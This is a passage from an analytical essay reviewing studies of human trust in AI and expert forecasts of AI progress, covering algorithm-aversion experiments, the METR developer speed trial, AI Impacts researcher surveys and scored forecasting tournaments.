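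Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the earlier work but gave participants no practice. When the alternative was another participant, 88 percent of people chose the algorithm, and when it was their own estimate, 66 percent did. The two sets of results are compatible because people start out trusting algorithms and lose some of that trust after seeing errors. But the starting preference doesn't appear everywhere. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings split about equally.

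In one experiment, they gave the same advice to 301 people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals, who repeated the weight guess and also predicted car sales, cyber sanctions and Brexit. The online group again relied more on advice from algorithms than from people. The professionals largely ignored advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their predictions were less accurate than those of the online group.

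This is weak evidence about practitioners, because the professionals' expertise was in world events. They were only slightly more confident than the online group that they knew what an algorithm was, and they dismissed human advice too. The result fits overconfidence among experts better than disappointment with machines. It does suggest a risk for AI engineers, who may also prefer their own impressions to someone else's trend line.

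### Why an easy mistake does more damage

Errors also differ in how much they affect people's trust. In 2006, human-factors researchers had people search for targets with an automated aid. For some participants, the aid failed on targets that a person could easily see, and for others, only on difficult ones. People who saw it fail on easy targets trusted it less on the difficult ones, disagreed with it more, and performed worse.

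Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain this with a simple model. A person assumes that a system has a single level of ability, that each task has a single level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose a strong system solves easy tasks 98 percent of the time and hard ones 40 percent, while a weak system solves them 80 and 10 percent of the time. If someone thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, these are the probabilities after one result:

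| Result | Probability that the system is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 9% |
| Fails a hard task | 40% |
| Solves an easy task | 55% |
| Solves a hard task | 80% |

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it works for school pupils. The error comes when people judge how easy a task is for a machine by how easy it is for a person, because the two may differ. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

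One experiment used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem right. The researchers asked 911 people to estimate its chance of success on particular problems. The average estimate was 80 percent, close to its actual score. But people estimated around 90 percent for the problems that were easiest for humans and about 65 percent for the hardest.

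In a second part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its result on another problem, and revised their estimate. Their confidence fell more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. The fitted effects imply that the difference between the easy and hard problems in the experiment was about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 points for successes.

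Human projection can therefore lead outsiders to overestimate a model after seeing it succeed, as well as lead engineers to underestimate it after seeing it fail. In this experiment, the effect was larger for successes. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems, since the two sets of successes differed more in difficulty than the two sets of failures. The researchers also suggest that a success on a hard problem may seem more relevant to another hard problem. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to think that silly mistakes influence people more than impressive feats do.

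In a longer experiment, participants spent 60 rounds giving mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and seeing whether their choice had solved them. Humans solved 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants then made a final choice for each colour, and the best policy was to use the AI only for green. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of the 59 participants chose it for both colours. When the experimenters called it a "black box", 15 percent of 58 did. The experiment shows that people can watch a system fail a third of the time and still trust it too much, but it can't show how common this mistake is, because the experimenters chose success rates that encourage it.

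The most realistic test used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. The experimenters paired its real failures so that both answers in a pair responded to essentially the same question and parents had rated them equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more natural. For example, advice on where to install a car seat and advice on baby food are both useless to someone who asked which car seat to buy, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the natural errors and about 450 saw the strange ones. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the second. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange errors led some parents to turn down a good product.

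An engineer who debugs a language model probably sees more strange errors than anyone else. If she reacts as the parents did, she will underrate the model. But she also has far more chances to learn which strange errors matter, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to test whether they learn this.

### From one answer to the next

People rarely see a model attempt the exact task they care about, so they have to generalise from other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people doing this for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to arithmetic.

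With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people mostly didn't change their estimates. The researchers so trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more such pairs. It predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours was likely to make people doubt that the model being judged could answer chemistry questions, while a right answer made little difference. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same asymmetry with an automated aid for identifying faults. The aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did.

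A rational person would often show the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that failures distort judgement. If someone thinks a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, a failure is more surprising than a success and should change their mind more. Their average belief after seeing the answer has to equal their belief before it, or they could have revised it in advance. Since they expect successes four times as often as failures, each failure has to move their belief four times as far. The asymmetry would be an error only if it were larger than people's expectations justified. The 46 and 32 percent figures are not enough to tell, because they measure how often people change their minds, not by how much.

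Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models by how well people's estimated beliefs matched each model's successes and failures, and varied how much a failure counted. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when successes and failures counted equally. It had the worst, 0.379, when failures counted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if 99 percent sure of its answer. The best score in that case was only 0.392, but the researchers concluded that a short interaction with a large model can leave people overconfident. One model they tested computed an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which people who had seen the first answer did not expect.

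This study also involved brief contact. Participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model before each revision. The researchers analyzed reactions only for the group as a whole, so they could not tell whether programmers react differently from anyone else.

### Magic without high expectations

The dazzled-outsider claim is about people who know little about how AI works. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied such people directly in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured AI literacy with tests of factual knowledge and receptivity with questions about using AI. In a poll of 301 people, 64 percent thought that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17 percent thought they would want to use it less.

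The minority was right. Among 234 undergraduates, those who scored lower on a 25-question test were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments. Ten fewer correct answers corresponded to about half a point more willingness on a five-point scale. Among 401 people online, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. The pattern also appeared in a representative US sample of 1,006 people. Those with less knowledge were more likely to agree that AI seems magical, which partly accounted for their greater interest.

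In a further study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues also asked how capable AI was of seven tasks, such as writing a news article, driving a car and composing a song. People with lower AI literacy rated it as less capable than people with higher literacy did, even though they felt more awe and fear and wanted to use it more. On this evidence, awe at a demonstration doesn't have to make outsiders overestimate AI.

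The studies are correlational, and scoring well on a quiz is very different from debugging models as a job. People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI only for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour. For other tasks, people with higher literacy were more receptive.

One of these results concerns the future. The researchers compared AI literacy and receptivity across 27 countries, measuring literacy with an index of AI skills and employment and receptivity with an international opinion survey. One of the four survey statements was that AI products would "profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years". Fewer people agreed with it in countries with more AI expertise. Both the proximity claim and the dazzled-outsider claim predict this, but a difference between countries may have little to do with the individuals in them. The countries also differ in wealth and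 education. When the researchers controlled for human development, the negative relationship between literacy and the four statements combined remained but shrank by about 40 percent. Nobody has compared people's answers with how much AI products went on to change their daily lives.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran an experiment closer to a practitioner's working life, a randomised trial published in July 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers working on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, with Claude models that were among the best available in early 2025.

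Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. It actually increased the time by 19 percent. When they had finished, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent. METR had also asked outside economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and they expected savings of 39 and 38 percent. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures are:

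| Forecast or result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured result is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 102 to 139 minutes, but even 102 minutes is far from any of the forecasts.

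Every group was too optimistic, and the people furthest from the work were the most optimistic. This supports the dazzled-outsider claim, at least for economists, but not the proximity claim, because the developers were closest to the failures and still expected too much. The machine-learning experts are harder to classify because they knew a great deal about AI but little about these particular projects. Their forecast was almost identical to the economists', so it seems that familiarity with the work, rather than with the technology, made people more cautious.

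The developers' second estimate is more surprising. They had spent many hours checking and correcting AI-written code, and they rejected more of it than they accepted. If contact with failure made people pessimistic, it should have done so here, but their estimate moved by 4 minutes when it should have moved by 43 to match the evidence. This may be because people judge time partly by effort, and waiting for a model and correcting its output takes less effort than writing code. A developer who wants to know whether AI saves time therefore needs to time the work, just as the engineer who wants to know how often a model fails needs to log its results.

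These developers used AI to build other software rather than building or testing AI systems, so they were not practitioners in the strict sense. They are closer to engineers who deploy models than to frontier-lab employees. The slowdown also may not apply to programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects so well that AI could add unusually little.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and reported the first results in early 2026. Developers returning from the original trial were about 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones were about 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR also had trouble keeping the comparison fair, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Those were probably tasks where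 AI helped a lot, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger and decided to change the study's design.

Developers' early 2025 forecast of 24 percent was badly wrong about the tools they were using, but close to what METR measured for the returning developers about a year later. Someone who concluded from this mistake that AI would remain useless for experienced programmers would have made a second mistake, about the rate of AI progress.

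### The experiment that nobody has run

Apart from the survey statement about the next three to five years, all these studies measure what people think of current machines. Dreyfuss and Raux come closest to addressing progress. In their theoretical appendix, human projection makes people adopt an improving technology too late and then use it for too much, but they did not test this experimentally. The results therefore don't show what people would forecast, because a person could lose a lot of trust in today's model without changing her view of how fast models are improving.

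In a direct test, researchers would recruit working engineers and people with no technical job, and randomly assign members of each group to different samples of one model's work. Some would spend two weeks diagnosing only its failed attempts at a fixed set of tasks. Others would see only successes, and a comparison group would see a representative mixture. Everyone would then estimate how often the model succeeds on those tasks and how often the best model a year from now will, and the researchers would pay them for accuracy on both estimates.

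Asking for both answers would separate the two kinds of error. These invented results show how, using the growth in the odds of success as the measure of expected progress:

| Attempts that people saw | Success today | Success in a year | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative mixture | 50% | 70% | 2.3-fold |
| Failures only, distorting just the level | 30% | 50% | 2.3-fold |
| Failures only, also distorting the rate | 30% | 35% | 1.3-fold |

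In the middle row, people who saw failures have a low opinion of the model but expect it to improve at the same rate as others expect. In the last row, they also expect slower improvement, which is the error that could put a forecast off by decades.

With 300 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by 25 percentage points, such an experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between groups. The researchers could measure that difference as soon as people answered, but they would have to wait a year to learn which group was closer to the truth. They would also need many sets of tasks from different fields, because a single surprising advance could make one group look right by luck. Some participants should also see how older models did on the same tasks. If that removed the effect, the problem would be missing information about past performance, which employers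 could fix at little expense.

Two weeks of seeing a model fail may not have the same effect as five years of it. A company that hires many engineers at once could test longer exposure by randomly assigning some of them to the team that investigates failures and collecting everyone's forecasts every few months. The new engineers would have similar training, the same employer and the same news about upcoming models, so a gap that opened between the two groups would almost certainly come from the work itself.

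## What AI researchers have predicted in surveys since 2016

Nobody has run that experiment, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with almost the same questions each time. Some of the things they forecast have since happened, so anyone can compare the early answers with events.

### How the survey works

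For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected the names of everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, such as the NeurIPS conference. The two earlier surveys had covered only two of these venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 2,778 replied, 15 percent of those with working addresses. Each respondent was offered $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to reply.

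Respondents publish research, some of them at frontier laboratories. The surveys leave out engineers who deploy released models but never write papers. Some respondents may also rarely work with failing systems, because researchers can publish at these conferences by proving theorems about learning.

The survey defines human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines working without help could do any task better than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour means machines could do the same for any occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is what matters. Each respondent is asked about only one definition, chosen at random.

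The answer format also varies. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event's probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimate the probability at three future dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years away. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time, then average all the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50 percent.

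An average of this kind can hide a lot of disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95, 50 and 5 percent, the survey's average would be 50 percent, although only one of them gave that estimate.

The fitted curves are also approximate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and noted that the type of curve used has two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. For one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. But using curves that match every answer exactly changed the overall result very little.

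### The dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these years for a 50 percent chance:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider list of venues doesn't explain the change, because researchers who had published at the original two venues gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. AI Impacts' report on the fourth survey, published in September 2026, is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

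Researchers kept debugging models throughout 2022 and 2023, and the dates they predicted still moved much earlier. Even if seeing failures every day had made those dates too late, it did not stop researchers from revising them when a striking new system appeared.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Researchers gave later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

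### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. But researchers predicted that it would come 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in the 2022 survey and 69 years after in the 2023 survey. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held the same views on average.

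Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may find it difficult to imagine machines doing every job.

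Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given probabilities and asked for dates, or given dates and asked for probabilities. In 2023, respondents given probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given dates put it 34 years away. The raw answers that Adamczewski reports for full automation are even further apart. The median respondent given probabilities expected an even chance in 70 years, while the median respondent given dates put the chance at 10 percent within 50 years.

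Most respondents probably had no settled view about AI timelines. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them worked on things like computer vision or robot arms and made up an answer when asked. Consistent with this, only 7.6 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. A date made up on the spot can hardly be a considered conclusion from years of watching models fail, although that experience may affect which dates feel reasonable.

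Respondents also disagreed with one another. Adamczewski combined the two questions into one estimate, with a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. When asked about occupations, one large group put the chance by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100 percent.

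Comparing groups across different surveys is risky when wording effects are this large. If researchers say 2116 and journalists say 2047, the whole difference could come from the question. A fair comparison has to use the same question in the same format, and the preceding questions should match too.

### Scoring the milestones

The survey also covers narrower achievements, which are easier to check. In 2023, Alexander took 32 milestones that had appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys and compared the median forecasts with what had happened. By his count, the 2016 forecasts were too late for six milestones and too early for six. The 2016 researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it first did so that year.

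In his table, all six milestones that arrived early had a median forecast of 2026. They included writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech as well as a person. None of the eleven milestones with a median forecast of 2023 or earlier arrived early. Five arrived within about a year of the forecast, and six, including folding laundry and beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, had not arrived when he wrote.

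The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have expected slightly too much progress in the short run and too little after that. Part of this pattern comes from scoring the forecasts in 2023. By then, a milestone predicted for 2026 could already have arrived early, but nobody could yet know whether it would arrive late.

The 2022 researchers did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they had forecast, and in eight of those cases they had given less than a 10 percent chance of the milestone arriving so soon. No milestones came later than forecast, but none could have been overdue in 2023 because the earliest of the researchers' 32 median dates was 2024.

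Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019 and wrote simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted these would happen in 2027 and 2025, respectively. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. ChatGPT is a fairer test of their predictions because it came out a few months after the survey closed. Alexander reports that the judges credited it with five milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

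The poker and Python answers are mistakes about how capable AI was, and they are hard to blame on the researchers' own failed experiments. The survey gives each person only a few randomly chosen tasks, so most of the researchers who predicted a date for the poker milestone had probably never worked on poker, though they worked on other AI systems.

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. If "six years" is the natural way to say that a problem is hard but not hopeless, people will say 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, although both reasoned the same way. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift that a fixed number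 of years would produce. People can reason this way whether or not they work with models.

The largest errors concern mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Todd reports that the December 2024 survey gave a median of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the September solution is correct, the December 2024 median was about 28 years too late.

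This is the sort of result that people cite for the proximity claim, but someone further from the models made almost the same mistake. Todd, a writer, had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by December 2027. To compare this with the researchers' answer, suppose they thought that the chance of a solution was the same every year. A median 29 and a half years away then implies this chance within three years:

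1 − 0.5^(3/29.5) ≈ 7 percent

On these numbers, the researchers were no more pessimistic than the writer. However, the comparison relies on the crude assumption of a constant yearly chance, and one writer can't represent a group.

### When researchers expect to be replaced

Respondents asked about full automation also estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They know the difficulties of AI research firsthand, and they expect it to take much longer to automate than driving or selling. Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 survey's dates for drivers and salespeople on a chart covering roughly the next decade, and those for surgeons and AI researchers on a chart that runs past 2150.

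This fits the proximity claim, but it has other explanations. AI research may be harder to automate than selling shoes. People in any job may also see difficulties in it that others miss. A survey could separate these explanations by asking drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers to predict when each of the four jobs will be automated. If each group put its own job last, the cause would be familiarity with the job rather than with failing models.

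The changes since 2016 fit the claim less well. In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for when machines would take over the jobs of drivers, salespeople and surgeons, but earlier dates for AI research, the job they knew best.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which published the research, with workers across the United States. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Part of the difference must come from the work itself, since people at an AI company write a lot of software, while many other jobs involve lifting, driving or caring for people.

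But Sacher and colleagues also found that the two groups disagreed about a forecast that doesn't depend on their jobs. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The proximity claim predicts the opposite. Failures may still lower the staff's expectations, but early news of new models may outweigh that effect.

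### Experience and background

If seeing failures gradually makes researchers cautious, those with long careers should predict later dates than newcomers. In one round of the survey, researchers with more years in the field gave only very slightly later dates for HLMI, and the correlation was close to zero. This is fairly weak evidence against the proximity claim, because a newcomer who debugs models every day may see more failures than a professor who supervises students.

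AI Impacts published a more detailed breakdown by seniority for a question about risk. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48 percent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. This does not show that senior researchers expect HLMI at a different date, since someone can expect HLMI soon and also expect it to go well.

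Where researchers studied has a much larger effect. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the figures were about 30 and 74 years. The two groups publish at the same conferences and presumably see similar failures, so exposure to failures probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 40 years. In a study comparing one laboratory's engineers with another country's journalists, such a gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of working closely with models.

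### Asking specialists how far they have come

In the early 2010s, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI specialists he met who had at least 20 years of experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. He asked about the past to avoid the weaknesses of long-range forecasts, reasoning that people know the history of their own subfield better than the future of the whole field. The usual answer was 5 to 10 percent, and most saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

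If a fraction *f* of the distance took *T* years and the pace stays the same, the time left is:

*T* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

If a researcher says that AI has covered 10 percent of the distance to human level in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. If the answer is 5 percent, the rest would take another 380 years. Hanson took such answers as a reason to expect human-level AI in centuries rather than decades.

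The AI Impacts survey includes a similar question, in which researchers estimate how much of the distance to human level their area has covered since they began working in it. In 2023, the median projection, assuming progress continued at the same rate, was 19 years to human level. A researcher who had worked in her area for ten years and thought it had covered about 35 percent of the distance would get this result.

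Both exercises ask people to judge past progress in their own area, but Hanson's points to a timeline of centuries and the survey's to two decades. Hanson spoke informally with a small number of people, while the survey is large and includes many who started recently. Language and vision systems also improved enormously in the years between. Specialists can therefore report either slow or fast progress, depending on when they are asked. The weak point in Hanson's method was the assumption that progress would continue at a constant pace.

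Most researchers surveyed have reported that progress in their area accelerated. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents thought it had been faster in the second half of their time working in the area, and 17 percent thought the first half. The 2016 figures were 67 and 10 percent. If researchers kept moving on to harder tasks, most of them still noticed the progress. Their answers may overstate the acceleration, because recent advances are easier to remember.

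Their direct forecasts don't look unusually pessimistic beside these answers either. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 24 years, five years longer than the typical projection from their own areas. They had good reason to add some years, because HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest. But the 19-year projection doesn't account for the acceleration that most of them reported. Their 93-year forecast for full automation is much harder to reconcile with what they said about their own work.

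### Comparing experts with everyone else

AI Impacts surveys only researchers, so its results can't show whether people further from AI would have given different dates. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made that comparison in a 2018 paper, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He asked AI experts, roboticists and non-experts when computers would match people across a wide range of skills and which occupations were at risk of automation. The experts typically gave dates decades later than the non-experts did and thought fewer occupations were at risk. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations.

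Both the proximity claim and the dazzled-outsider claim predict that non-experts will give earlier dates than researchers, and Walsh's survey is the clearest example involving researchers. But it can't show which group was wrong until computers reach the level he asked about. Non-experts who choose to answer a survey about AI may also be more enthusiastic than the general public. Researchers' HLMI dates have since moved earlier, towards what non-experts expected, but that doesn't show the non-experts were right.

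The order in Walsh's results is also the reverse of the one at Anthropic eight years later. Walsh's experts were researchers, many of whom had no access to the most capable models, while Anthropic's staff build them. By the time of the Anthropic results, the public had also been using AI directly for several years. Either of these differences, or the different questions, could have changed the order.

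Other recent surveys have asked researchers mainly about their opinions of AI and its risks. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether the loudest voices in public debate represent the field. According to AI Impacts, about 4 percent of those contacted replied. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. People who expect rapid progress have the most reason to want it slowed, so this result is not a forecast of slow progress.

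### Testing the four predictions

The surveys can test whether groups closer to model failures give later dates, if a more distant group answers the same question. Walsh's results support this prediction, but Anthropic's contradict it. The effect therefore seems to depend on which practitioners take part, and perhaps on the year.

The surveys provide only half of a test of whether groups closer to the technology underestimate progress more in forecasts that can be scored, because they include no outsiders for comparison. Researchers' 2022 forecasts were too slow on the milestones that had arrived by 2023, and their 2024 forecast was far too slow on mathematics. Forecasting tournaments and panels include outsiders, and they are also a better test of whether outsiders expect too much, because their questions can be scored within a few years.

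The surveys provide almost no evidence about whether more contact with model failures lowers an individual's forecast. According to Alexander, 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. That is a small group to follow, and the survey didn't measure how much time anyone had spent with failing models.

The AI Impacts data could provide a better test of the proximity claim than anyone seems to have run on them so far. The survey assigns tasks at random and also asks which area of AI a respondent has worked in longest. For each milestone that has been reached, one could compare the forecasts of specialists in that area with those of other researchers. In 2023, each task received about 250 forecasts. If one respondent in 20 specialized in the relevant area, each task would have about 12 specialist forecasts, and the 32 tasks shared with the earlier surveys would have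 about 400 in total, or fewer if some respondents were not asked about their area. If specialists consistently forecast later dates than their colleagues for the same milestones, that would be good evidence for the proximity claim, since both groups publish at the same conferences and answered the same questions in the same month.

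## Scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

The organisers scored the first 38 questions with known answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these concern tests of AI. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages. The fourth question asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

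| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred. If the proximity claim were right, the experts would have been more surprised, but they were less surprised on every question. They gave the outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Because one improvement in language models can raise all four scores, the outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would make the experts' forecasts look 65 times better, but that is valid only for independent outcomes.

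The experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

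Overall, a sample of educated members of the public scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the typical individual participant. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament's experts as specialists in fields relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A person can qualify as an AI expert by studying AI's dangers or regulation without ever debugging a model. The published scores group everyone with AI expertise together, so they don't show how many worked hands-on with models or how accurate those people were. The tournament therefore provides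 only indirect evidence about how working with AI, rather than knowing about it, affects forecasts.

### What researchers say in the hallway

Forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group built the MATH benchmark, point the other way. In August 2021, when the best model solved 6.9 percent of the benchmark's problems, he commissioned forecasts of future scores from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. They had expected the odds of a correct answer to double in a year, but the odds rose almost 14-fold.

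The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57 percent when the result was 68 percent. But they somewhat overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

Steinhardt thought the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had been surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model. This is the best evidence in the scored record for the proximity claim, since it concerns people who knew firsthand how badly models did mathematics. But Steinhardt pointed out that none of those researchers had written down a forecast, and he invited them to do so for the following year.

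A year later the order had reversed. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked his own forecasts equal first with those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. His forecasts were good, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th.

The ranking of the tournament groups is indirect, because they had forecast MMLU scores for 2024 and Steinhardt was writing in 2023. He compared their forecasts with the newer Metaculus forecast instead of the actual result. Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance that the score would exceed a level the superforecasters had thought only 5 percent likely to be passed, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts' equivalent level. By this measure, both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters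 more so.

The experts may have done better partly because they had more recent information. In the summer of 2022, at about the time the tournament's first forecasts were due, a model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7 to 50 percent. The superforecasters' first forecast gave only a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent by 2024. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. One participant, commenting under Steinhardt's post, says they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

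*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, treats the two years together as a sign that researchers improved their calibration while superforecasters did not. The evidence for that change is weaker than the review suggests, because the researchers' first-year "forecasts" were Steinhardt's impressions of informal conversations. Steinhardt attributed the change mostly to effort. In the second year, experts wrote down numbers and could earn a little money for being right, and those who volunteered may have been the better forecasters. If that is correct, some of the pessimism attributed to practitioners comes from how they talk, and an engineer who complains about a model at lunch might predict much faster progress if she had to bet on it.

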